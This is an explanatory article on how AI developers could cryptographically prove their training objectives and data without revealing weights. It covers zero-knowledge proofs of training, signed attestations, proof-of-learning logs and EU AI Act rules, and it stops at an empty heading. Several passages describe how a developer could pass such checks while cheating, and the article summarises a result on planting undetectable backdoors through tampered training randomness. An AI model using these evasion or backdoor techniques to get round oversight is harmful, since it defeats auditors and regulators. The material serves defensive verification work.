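# Cryptographic attestation of training objectives without disclosing model weights

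## What a developer might have to prove about its training

Companies that build large AI models publish descriptions of how they trained them, and outsiders mostly have to take those descriptions on trust. With cryptographic attestation of training objectives, the developer supplies evidence that it trained a model toward the goals and on the data it names, and an outsider checks that evidence without receiving the model. The evidence can come from recomputing a sample of the training steps (proof-of-learning), from a mathematical proof about the run that reveals none of its hidden contents (a zero-knowledge proof of training), or from a processor that signs a record of the code it loaded (a trusted execution environment, or TEE).

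### Weights, losses and what training does with them

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and produces probabilities for the next word. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example and low when it does well. If the model gave a very low probability to the word that actually came next, the loss on that word is large.

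The adjusting goes in small steps. The training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss on them. It then computes, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The list of these rates is the *gradient*. Finally the program moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. With $w$ for the weights, $B$ for the batch and $\eta$ for the step size, one gradient step is

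$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}}; B)$$

Real training programs add refinements, such as running averages of past gradients, but follow the same basic procedure. The model is the set of weights left after the last of very many steps. Someone with the complete file of weights could test how the model behaves, but the file does not contain a record of the losses, data or steps that produced them.

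The *training objective* is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. It is usually a sum of several *loss terms*, one for each thing the developer wants, with each term multiplied by a *loss weight*, written λ. The loss weight sets how much that term counts relative to the others. People choose the loss weights, normally before the run starts, and these are separate from the model's own weights.

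Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers of chat assistants often use a *reward model*. They collect judgements about which of two answers is better, train the reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The objective is now to maximise a reward, which can be a weighted sum of several rewards, just as a loss can be a weighted sum of several terms.

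The *data mixture*, the proportions in which batches draw on different sources, also affects how much each goal influences training. If safety examples make up a larger share of each batch, they can have more influence on each training step even if λ stays the same.

### Why outsiders ask and developers withhold

An assistant's training goals can conflict. If it refuses every question about toxicology to avoid helping a poisoner, it also gives no help to a nurse treating an overdose. The developer decides how much weight to give each goal, partly by setting λ. A hospital that buys the assistant has reason to ask what the developer decided, as does a regulator or a rival developer that has promised to take the same precautions. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act will similarly require providers of high-risk AI systems to document the "decisions about any possible trade-off made" in meeting the Act's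 technical requirements.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) distinguishes assessing a system from verifying a claim about it. Working out what data a model was trained on is assessment, while checking a claim that it was trained on a particular dataset is verification. Attesting a training objective is verification, because the developer first says what it did and the outsider needs to learn only whether that is true.

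The simplest way for an outsider to verify training would be to repeat the run with the developer's weights, data and code, but developers refuse to hand these over. Anyone who copies the weights has the product without the cost of making it, and can train the safety measures out of it. Reuel and colleagues write that developers worry mainly about intellectual property theft and misuse when opening their models to outside researchers, and that even narrow access leaks some information. Researchers have worked out the internal width of proprietary models from the raw scores that one kind of interface returns, though how much of a practical threat this poses is unclear. Data may contain personal information or licensed material, and code contains methods that a competitor would like to have. Even loss weights can be worth hiding, since finding good ones may take many expensive trial runs.

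### One claim that is really four

Suppose a developer says this about its assistant: we trained it on a helpfulness loss plus 0.5 times a safety loss, half of the examples came from our safety set, and we used nothing else. In symbols, the objective is

$$L(w) = L_{\text{help}}(w) + \lambda \, L_{\text{safe}}(w), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

Buyers and regulators are likely to also take it to mean that the finished assistant sensibly balances the two goals. That makes four claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

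| Kind of claim | In the example | One way for it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe claim | The code minimised the helpfulness loss plus 0.5 times the safety loss | The code used λ = 0.05 |
| Data claim | Half of the examples came from the safety set | The share was a tenth |
| Completeness claim | No other data, loss terms or steps shaped the model | After the declared run, the developer trained for another day on something else |
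| Outcome claim | On stated test questions, the model refuses most harmful requests and still answers most harmless ones | The model refuses far too much, or far too little |

Strictly, a data claim is a kind of recipe claim. It has its own row because a developer can use the right loss with the wrong data, and because the evidence for each differs. Reuel and colleagues point out that showing a dataset to be free of harmful or copyrighted material does not establish that the model was trained on it, since the developer may have used a different one.

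The developer also has to prove the loss weight and the data share together, because a weight of 0.5 is ambiguous without the share. One developer might average each loss over its own examples and then add the two averages, with the safety loss multiplied by 0.5. The safety loss then counts half as much as the helpfulness loss, whatever the mixture. Another might multiply the loss on each safety example by 0.5 and then average over the whole batch. With a safety share of $p$, the safety loss then counts $\lambda p/(1-p)$ times as much as the helpfulness loss. The two methods give the same ratio at $p = 1/2$, but at $p = 1/4$ the second gives about 0.17, a third of what the first gives. The developer could still truthfully say that λ was 0.5.

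A log can show that the listed steps took place, but not that "nothing else" did, because a developer can leave steps out. Taken literally, the claim is also nearly always false, because developers rarely build an assistant from random weights. They start from a model that has already learned to predict large amounts of text, under a different loss and on different data. The claim therefore has to cover either the whole history of the weights or only what happened after a named *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

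The outcome claim is about how much of one goal the finished model trades for a gain in the other. It concerns behaviour on stated inputs, and a developer could make it without describing the training.

### Fixing hidden data so that nobody can change it later

Before anyone can prove something about hidden data, they have to commit to one version of it. The basic tool for this is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string, so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. SHA-256, the most common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single word or an entire library, and moving one comma in the input gives a completely different result.

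A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes hidden data, usually pictured as a sealed envelope on a public table. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, it must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that the person who made it cannot later open it to reveal different data.

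A hash of the value alone is binding but may not hide much. If the developer publishes the hash of "0.5", an outsider can hash 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on until one matches. To prevent this, the developer can hash the value together with a long random number, which it keeps secret until it wants to reveal the value.

For a training run, a developer would naturally make a cryptographic commitment to the *training specification*: architecture, loss, loss weights, optimiser (the exact rule for updating the weights), data order, random seeds and number format. If the developer publishes the commitment before the run begins, it cannot switch to a better-sounding specification afterwards. It could still ignore the specification during training, because the commitment only establishes what the developer promised to do.

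A *Merkle tree* lets a developer commit to a whole corpus and later prove that one document belongs to it without revealing the others. With a single hash of the entire corpus, checking one document would mean revealing all of them. To build the tree, the developer hashes every document, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a document belongs to the corpus, the developer reveals the document and the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recompute the path up to the published root. For a corpus of 15 million documents, the path has at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

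### What counts as a proof

In cryptography, a proof is a procedure between two parties. The *prover* (here the developer) makes a claim and supplies evidence, and the *verifier* (the outsider) checks it. Balan and colleagues list three properties that a zero-knowledge proof must have, and an old example illustrates all three. A woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks her whether he swapped them.

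*Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim succeeds: if the colours differ, she answers correctly every time. (This has nothing to do with the completeness claim above. The shared word is an accident of terminology.)

*Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim with only a small, stated probability. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right in all twenty rounds is about one in a million.

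*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The friend becomes sure that the colours differ but does not learn which ball is red.

Most practical systems weaken soundness slightly, stopping only cheats with limited computing power. Cryptographers call such a system an argument, though Balan and colleagues, like many others, use "zero-knowledge proof" for both. The verifier also needs proof that the developer has a dataset with the committed hash that leads to these weights, because a proof that such a dataset exists would be worth little. For comparison, some 257-bit inputs must share a SHA-256 hash, since there are twice as many inputs as outputs, so proving that such a pair exists is trivial. Nobody can produce a pair, however, so a proof that the prover *knows* one would be startling.

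*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes what a verifier gets, in general, as a certificate that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. In a training run, the program is the training code, the input is the data, loss weights and random seeds, and the output is the final model weights. The certificate doesn't show whether the program does what people wanted. If someone filled the "safety set" with cooking recipes, the proof of faithful execution would still be valid.

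Allen and colleagues also warn that people in the cryptocurrency world often say "ZK" (zero-knowledge) when they mean only that a proof is *succinct*, that is, short and quick to check. A succinct proof does not necessarily hide anything, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret has to make sure its proof is zero-knowledge as well as succinct.

### A signature shows who said it

A digital signature proves much less. The holder of a private key attaches a tag to a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the tag, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid tag for a new message. A signature therefore shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement is true.

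The difference is easy to miss because engineers use the word "attestation" for both things. A good example is the scheme in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is dated 31 March 2026 and was set to expire on 2 October 2026. It is not a standard, and IETF rules allow such drafts to be cited only as work in progress.

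Sharif proposes a chain of signed records. The first holds the Merkle root of the training corpus. The next holds hashes of the model's weights and of the corpus record. Later records cover the model's compressed versions and its deployment, and a signature on each answer links it to the earlier records. A customer could check that the answer came from the holder of the deployment's key and follow the links back to the corpus record.

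The sample corpus record in the draft covers 15 million documents and lists all of them as licensed. A provider that had scraped half its corpus without permission could sign the same claim. A developer could also train on one corpus, hash another, and sign a weight record that links to the one it didn't use, and every check in Sharif's verification procedure would pass. None of the record formats has a field for the loss or the loss weights, so the 0.5 in the running example would not appear in any record.

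Such records are still useful because they commit the developer to an account early, and a developer that has signed a false statement will have trouble disowning it if a leak or a lawsuit reveals the truth. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a short position paper, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that signed records cover more of the training process: versions of the data and how the developer sampled it, training scripts and configuration, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, hashed random seeds, and a checksum of the logs. A loss weight would normally sit in the scripts or the configuration, so these records would cover it, though the signer would still be vouching for its own work. Tan and colleagues intend the records to be checked when an organisation decides whether to let a model into its systems, and they concede that subtle planted behaviours may escape this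 check.

### Who wants better evidence now

Current rules rely largely on developers' own reports. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation that covers the training process and give it to the authorities on request. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they are classed as posing systemic risk, but their providers must still publish the summary.

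The summary is deliberately coarse because the required template balances transparency against trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers give the amount of each type of content only in broad ranges. They list the large public datasets they used, and for scraped material they name the top 10 per cent of domains, with a lower requirement for small firms. In the running example, a reader could learn that a safety set existed but would probably not learn that it supplied half of the examples. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

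Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries published up to 12 January 2026 and found five. Many major providers had released updated models by then without publishing one. Fines were not yet possible, so the count may be different now. They also built a scheme of 242 metrics for judging how transparent and useful a summary is. Correctness is one of the qualities they want to score, but a reader who has only the summary can check it for gaps and contradictions and cannot compare it with the training run.

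The Act's stricter tier depends on training compute, another quantity that the developer is best placed to count. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to this threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The July text still has the same figure.

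Researchers want stronger evidence than reports. On 17 May 2026 more than 100 of them met at a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development, which the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted alongside a security conference. FAR.AI's account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes two groups who might use such evidence. Auditors want to examine models that they may not hold, and developers or governments that agreed to slow down together would need to show each other that they had. Much of the discussion concerned *inference*, the running of a finished model, and in particular how to prove which version of a model is answering. Proving this looked feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

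One suggested direction for future research is assurance of training, such as evidence of how much computation a run used. Groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed zero-knowledge proofs of that amount. Such a proof could show whether a model is above or below the EU's computation threshold, but two runs that use the same amount of computation can have entirely different loss weights.

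## Where the objective appears in the statement being proved

A verifier who accepts a zero-knowledge proof learns that one exact mathematical statement is true. A developer that wants to prove something about a loss weight must therefore include the loss weight in the statement, and small differences in wording change what the verifier can conclude.

### The training relation

A common starting point is the definition in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg and colleagues, 2023). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the prover's assertion that it obtained a committed model by running a declared learning algorithm on a committed dataset.

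That summary leaves two things implicit: where the weights started, and what exactly "a declared learning algorithm" includes. Some systems make the starting point explicit. In *zkDL* (2023), a proof system for training neural networks, one commitment covers the data, the labels and the initial weights together. For the running example it helps to give each part its own commitment: $C_0$ to the initial weights $w_0$, $C_D$ to the dataset $D$, $C_S$ to the training specification $S$, and $C_T$ to the final weights $w_T$. The statement is then that the prover knows values that match all four commitments and satisfy

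$$w_T = \text{Run}(S, w_0, D)$$

Here Run is a public program that reads a specification and carries it out. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of models built from decision trees, likewise requires anyone who produces a valid proof to know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm derives from it.

The loss is inside Run. For each step $t$, Run picks a batch $B_t$ by the rule in the specification, computes a gradient, and moves the weights:

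$$g_t = \nabla L_{\text{help}}(w_t; B_t) + \lambda_t \, \nabla L_{\text{safe}}(w_t; B_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = \text{Update}(w_t, g_t)$$

Most optimisers also carry running averages from step to step, and the specification must state their initial values. The code for the two loss terms and the loss weights $\lambda_t$ both come from $S$. The weights have a subscript $t$ because a developer can change them during the run.

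A false λ makes the equation fail. Suppose a model has a single weight of 1, the step size is 0.1, the helpfulness gradient is 0.2 and the safety gradient is −0.4. With λ = 0.5, the total gradient is 0 and the weight stays at 1. With λ = 0.05, the total gradient is 0.18 and the weight moves to 0.982. If a developer trained with 0.05 but committed to 0.5, its weight would be 0.982 while Run would produce 1, so the verifier needs no separate check on λ.

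A loss can also appear in a statement as a measurement. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to finished weights, an auditor picks some text, and the developer proves the value of a chosen loss on that text. The proof leaves out the gradients and the optimiser. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) accordingly separates proofs that cover every update step from proofs that certify a property of the result. A developer could use the same safety loss in both. Using it in the training relation would prove a recipe claim, that the developer trained the model to reduce this loss, with a weight of 0.5. If the loss were only a measurement, the developer would prove an outcome claim, that the finished model scores 1.3 on these texts, regardless of how the developer achieved that score.

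### Hiding the objective and proving a condition on it

According to Balan and colleagues, a zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a developer trained a model by some *public* algorithm. The data and model weights stay secret, but anyone can read the loss function, so the proof doesn't help a developer that wants to hide its loss weights.

The specification can itself be a hidden input to the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose this for large pre-training runs in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, though nobody has yet built their design. Their specification describes one complete training step in machine-readable form, including the architecture, number format, batch size and random seeds. The auditor sees only its hash. A public program reads the hidden specification and checks the run against it, and the same program would work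 for a small prototype or a frontier model. They think an outsider could infer only the number of layers and the rough size of the model.

If the specification is hidden, the verifier learns only that the developer followed *some* specification, which could set λ to zero. The statement therefore also needs a *predicate* $P$, a public yes-or-no test that the hidden specification must pass. The prover shows that $w_T = \text{Run}(S, w_0, D)$ and that $P(S)$ is true for the same $S$. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want developers to publish claims of this sort before training, for example that a run contains no reinforcement-learning phase, or that its total computation stays under a limit that the proof enforces as the run proceeds. A condition on a loss weight would work the same way.

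A developer can satisfy the predicate "a safety term is present and its weight is at least 0.5 at every step" with a safety weight of 0.5 and a helpfulness weight of 100. The predicate therefore also has to fix the helpfulness weight at 1 or bound the ratio of the two weights, and it has to rule out a third term that works against the safety term. The minimum has to apply at every step because, if the predicate only bounded the average, the developer could set the safety weight to 1 for the first half of the run and 0 for the second, and the second half could undo much of the first.

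With those repairs, and with the data share added, the running example looks like this:

| Part of the run | What the verifier sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Commitments to the initial and final weights | The weights themselves |
| Data | A Merkle root for each of the two sets | The documents, and which step used which |
| Helpfulness loss | That its weight is 1 | Its code |
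| Safety loss | Its code, and that its weight is never below 0.5 | The actual weight at each step |
| Other loss terms | That there are none | |
| Data mixture | That half of every batch comes from the safety set | The rule that picks the examples |
| Optimiser, step sizes, random seeds | That they match the commitment | Their values |

The developer discloses everything in the middle column. Claiming exactly λ = 0.5 gives away the secret, whereas claiming a lower bound keeps most of it. But several bounds together can reveal nearly the exact value. Balan and colleagues imagine providers answering audit requests by computing a function of the hidden data or model and proving the answer correct. An auditor free to choose the questions would ask whether λ is above 0.5, then above 0.75 or 0.25, and so on. Ten answers would narrow a number between 0 and 1 to a range about 0.001 wide. A refusal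 to answer also reveals information. The two sides would do better to agree on the predicates before the run and allow no others afterward.

### How a true statement can mislead

Suppose the predicate only requires a term labelled "safety" with enough weight. A developer could write a safety function that returns zero on every input. Its gradient would be zero, so the model would train on helpfulness alone, and the proof would still be valid. A function that always returns 7 would have the same effect, because training uses only the gradient. One that returns a tenth of the real loss would reduce a weight of 0.5 to an effective 0.05. This is why the table lists the safety code as public. A developer that wants to keep the code secret would have to prove something about what the code computes, which is harder.

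Even public code may not be enough. Liang and colleagues write the standard language-model loss with a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that marks which words count, so that a model can learn from the answers in its examples and ignore the questions. If the mask is all zeros, this standard loss is zero. The mask usually comes with the data, so the predicate has to cover the data as well, but the relation takes the committed dataset as given. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies how well a model should perform beyond its training examples, excludes from its threat model any provider who can freely choose or forge the committed dataset.

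An easier trick exploits $C_0$ and leaves the loss unchanged. The developer trains for months with no safety term, commits to the result as its "initial weights", and then proves one honest step with λ = 0.5. The statement is true. The verifier can rule this out only by knowing where $w_0$ came from. If a public rule generates $w_0$ from a random seed, the statement covers the model's entire training history. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on adapting existing language models, instead requires a public starting model. Anyone can then examine that model, though how it was trained may be unknown.

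Developers could also chain proofs by using the final commitment of one run as the initial commitment of the next. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with pre-training because, they argue, if nobody can verify that stage, nobody can verify anything built on it. Their design does not yet cover the reinforcement learning that often follows, which is often where a chat assistant's balance between helpfulness and safety gets set. A developer would currently have to join two kinds of proof, and the one for reinforcement learning, which may be the more important, does not exist yet.

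The same gap can open after the certified run if the developer trains the model further on something else and deploys the new weights. The proof about $w_T$ is still correct, but customers are using a different model. Closing the gap requires tying each answer to $C_T$. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes *verifiable inference*, in which the provider proves that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. A customer can compare the commitment in that proof with $C_T$. If they match, no later training can have changed the weights behind that answer. The check covers only the weights, so a hidden instruction placed before every conversation can still change an assistant's behaviour a great deal.

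Such a strict identity check also rejects models from honest developers. Before deployment, they often *quantise* a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it runs with less compute, and the rounded weights do not match $C_T$. The developer can fix this by adding a fifth commitment, $C_Q$, and proving that it contains $\text{Round}(w_T)$ for a public rounding rule. This takes one pass over the weights, a trivial amount of work compared with the training run. The customer then checks answers against $C_Q$. Any tests run on $w_T$ need to be repeated on the rounded model, because rounding can change its behaviour.

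Proof systems can also introduce a mismatch between the calculation they prove and the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that earlier systems convert models to fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has a set number of digits after the point, while the chips that train large models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Akgül and colleagues use fixed-point arithmetic and set explicit limits on the error. Liang and colleagues run their proof on an integer copy of the weights. In each case the certificate applies to the version used in the proof. If the developer serves the floating-point version, the verifier needs some argument that the two are close enough.

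### When the commitments have to be made

The relation doesn't constrain when commitments are made, so a developer can finish a run, commit to everything afterwards, and give a valid proof. If the proof of every step is sound and the starting point is known, the developer still can't pass off a λ = 0.05 run as λ = 0.5 unless it finds other data and settings that lead to exactly the same weights. But it can train forty models, keep the one it likes, and commit to that run alone, without the verifier learning of the other thirty-nine.

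Late commitment is worse for outcome claims. Liang and colleagues have the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, because the developer could otherwise tune the model to the test. Another reason to commit early, given by Akgül and colleagues, is that tests on a finished model cannot reliably confirm or refute that a particular record was in its training data. If the developer did not commit to the data beforehand, there may be no good way to reconstruct it.

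Publishing a hash on a dated public record shows that the commitment existed by that date, but not that the run came later. To establish that, the run has to depend on something nobody knew when the developer committed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do this with what they call a *genesis proof*. After the developer publishes its commitments, the auditor names random positions in the dataset. The developer performs one full training step on the examples at those positions and proves that it did so faithfully. The resulting weights become the first link in the public record of the run. The developer could not have computed that step, or anything that builds on it, before learning the positions.

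A developer can still abandon a run that is going badly and restart with new commitments, though if all commitments are public, the verifier can at least count the attempts. Choosing when to stop a run gives the developer a milder form of the same freedom. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), the developer commits to the weights and attaches a proof after every training step, and need not fix the number of steps in advance. This is convenient, but it lets the developer compare many checkpoints and release the one it prefers. A verifier concerned about this should ask for the specification to include the number of steps or a stopping rule.

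### Who chooses the random numbers

Training programs use random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and often do other things. A training run has a single result only if the specification fixes all of these numbers. Otherwise, the verifier can check only whether the final weights are one of many possible results, and the developer can choose among them.

A developer can meet the stated objective and still weaken the safety set's effect through the order of the data. Developers usually shrink the step size towards zero as training ends. Suppose that half of all examples come from the safety set, as claimed, but the developer puts nearly all of them in the final stretch, where each step hardly moves the weights. The data share and λ are both as stated, but the safety set has had little effect. Requiring half of *every batch* to come from the safety set prevents this. The developer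 could still put the most important safety examples last, so it is safer to order them randomly. A shuffle need not expose the data. Akgül and colleagues offer one way of picking batches that anyone can replay and another that hides which examples went into each batch.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a prover who picks the seed, the short number from which a program generates all its random numbers, can bias the model while running the algorithm correctly. A developer could try a thousand seeds and keep the model it prefers.

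Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a much stronger result about *backdoors*, hidden mechanisms that let whoever holds a secret key change a model's output at will. The result applies to a simple kind of classifier whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the last layer. For any distribution of data, a malicious trainer can produce such a classifier together with a key, then use the key to flip the classification of any input by altering the input very slightly. Nobody without the key can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one in any feasible amount of time, even with all the weights and the training data.

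The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. A dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that it used the right code and data would still be valid. Showing the verifier the random numbers would not expose the tampering, because the altered numbers also look random.

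Committing to the random numbers is therefore not enough, and the verifier also needs some assurance about how the developer got them. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The verifier can supply the randomness, the developer can prove that it sampled the numbers properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. A two-party version would suit the running example. The developer commits to its specification, its data and a secret random string. The verifier then publishes its own string, and a public rule combines the two strings into the seed, so neither side can steer the result. The verifier cannot work out the data order because the developer's string stays secret. The shuffled run cannot have taken place before the commitments because the seed did not exist until the verifier published its string.

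It is unclear how far the danger extends to large language models. Their training changes the random initial weights over many steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted only in the randomness could survive that. They do construct another backdoor that survives further training, but the trainer has to alter the network itself to plant it, and a proof of the training relation would expose the alteration unless the specification allowed it.

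One could also try to leave the seed out of the statement. Tan, Gascón and colleagues prove that the finished weights are close to the best ones for the stated objective, however the developer found them. The objective then appears in the statement as the definition of "best", and the size of the proof no longer depends on the number of training steps. But this requires a *convex* loss, which is shaped like a single bowl and has one lowest value, and the losses of large neural networks are not convex.

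Verified training works best when the customer specifies the algorithm and the provider contributes only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the problem is considerably harder when the provider also supplies the expertise. They consider this difficulty more serious than the computation that proofs require, and they leave it for future work. A developer of an AI assistant is in this position because it writes the specification that it later proves it followed.

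## Checking a run by recomputing some of its steps

The most direct way to check a developer's account of its training is to repeat part of the training. The verifier takes a saved copy of the weights, runs the next few steps with the stated data and loss, and checks whether the result agrees with the next saved copy. Repeating everything would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier repeats only a few steps. Choosing those steps and deciding how closely the results must match have both proved harder than they first appear.

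### What the log holds and how the verifier uses it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues turned this idea into a full procedure in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer saves the weights every $n$ steps. For every step, the developer also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings, including the step size, the optimiser and the loss. In the running example, λ = 0.5 would be one of these settings. After training, the developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.

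The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the developer says they were random, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether they look like draws from the stated distribution. The test can detect even a small amount of training. In one experiment, a small image classifier failed it after seven training steps on average. The test would not detect the tampered random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. If the developer started from an existing model, it needs a log for that model as well, and so on back to a random start.

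Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive saved copies. In each *epoch* (one pass through the training data) it picks the few largest moves. For each of these it loads the earlier copy $W_t$, asks for the examples, checks them against their hashes, and carries out the $n$ steps itself. With $W'_{t+n}$ for its own result and $W_{t+n}$ for the copy in the log, it accepts if

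$$d(W'_{t+n}, W_{t+n}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance, such as the ordinary straight-line one, and $\delta$ is a tolerance that the verifier sets beforehand.

Jia and colleagues check the largest steps because a false log may contain a single impossible jump, for instance where someone has joined parts of two unrelated runs. In their tests, the jump was far larger than any honest step, and checking the largest step in each epoch found it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

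Storage is a problem. The test networks took 390 steps per epoch for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. Saving the weights after every step lets the verifier recompute only one step per epoch, or 200 in total, but the log then holds 78,000 copies of the model. Saving them once per epoch reduces the log to about 200 copies, but checking one interval per epoch then means repeating the whole run. For a language model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a thousand copies would take 200 terabytes.

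The verifier also receives the examples for every step it checks and intermediate weights, which late in the run are nearly as valuable as the finished model. If it checks one step in each of the 200 epochs, a given example stays unseen with probability $(1-1/390)^{200}$, about 0.6, so the verifier sees about 40 per cent of the dataset. With five steps per epoch, it sees 92 per cent. Jia and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods could hide the data, though this would add overhead. To protect the weights as well, the developer would have to trust the verifier completely or run the recomputation inside a TEE.

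### Why the same step gives different numbers

Computers round the result of every operation to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

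The graphics processors (GPUs) that train most neural networks split long sums among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that GPU models split the sums differently because they have different numbers and sizes of computing units. Variable delays in fetching data from memory also change the order of addition. The resulting differences in the results are tiny, but they grow because each training step builds on the one before. Srivastava and colleagues found that three types of GPU produced different models even with the same software version and random seed and the library's deterministic settings switched on.

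Jia and colleagues measured how fast the gap grows relative to the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Repeating a single step of the smaller network's training gave an error of at most about 0.1 per cent of that distance. Repeating the whole run from the same initial weights with the same batches gave an error of 96 per cent, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Deterministic settings reduced this to 57 per cent, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches and set $\delta$ above the honest error and well below the distance between independently trained models.

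Any such tolerance leaves room to cheat. In the one-weight example from the previous section, the false λ moved the weight to 0.982 instead of leaving it at 1, and a verifier with a tolerance of 0.02 would accept that. Honest errors also tend to cancel out over many steps, whereas a false loss weight can keep pushing the same way. If rounding errors were independent and each had size $\delta$, 10,000 of them would typically add up to about $100\,\delta$. Deliberate errors of the same size, all in one direction, would add up to $10{,}000\,\delta$. (Real training can magnify or shrink both, so these figures only illustrate the difference.)

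### Why a forged log was supposed to cost as much as training

Jia and colleagues mainly considered a thief who has stolen a finished model and wants a log that would let them claim to have trained it. The thief knows the model's architecture, loss and training data, but does not have the intermediate copies or the random numbers from the real run. The scheme is secure if every way of producing an acceptable log takes at least as much work as training the model.

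For that to hold, the verifier must be able to recompute honest steps closely enough that false ones stand out. The measurements above were the evidence for this premise, later called *reproducibility*. The steps the verifier checks must also include at least one false step if the log contains any. This second premise is *representativeness*, and the evidence for it was that checking the largest moves exposed the joined logs.

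Finally, a thief who knows the finished weights must not be able to produce a log of genuine training steps with less computation than honest training takes. Jia and colleagues considered whether the thief could work backwards from the stolen weights, one training step at a time, to recover the real history or make up another. The thief has practically no chance of recovering the real one, because hardware noise enters every step and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Making one up is also difficult, because there is no known formula for reversing a training step in a deep network. A numerical search has to compute at least one gradient to test a candidate, which already takes about as much computation as an honest step. When Jia and colleagues tried to save computation by taking longer steps backwards, the errors quickly became too large. When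 they reversed all 50 steps of a model's training, they arrived at weights that failed the test for a random start.

The thief can also train forwards from a fresh start, steering towards the stolen weights. The obvious way to steer is to add a loss term that measures the distance to those weights, but the thief would have to record that term in the log, which would reveal the theft.

Jia and colleagues prove that the noise accumulates. They state the claim about the cost of working backwards as a conjecture.

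Unlike the thief, a developer that lies about λ has already paid for a training run and has every intermediate copy. High forging costs hardly deter it, because it needs only a log that records λ as 0.5 and passes the check. A hospital or a regulator relies on reproducibility and representativeness for protection from such a developer, and these are the premises that failed.

### Which premises failed

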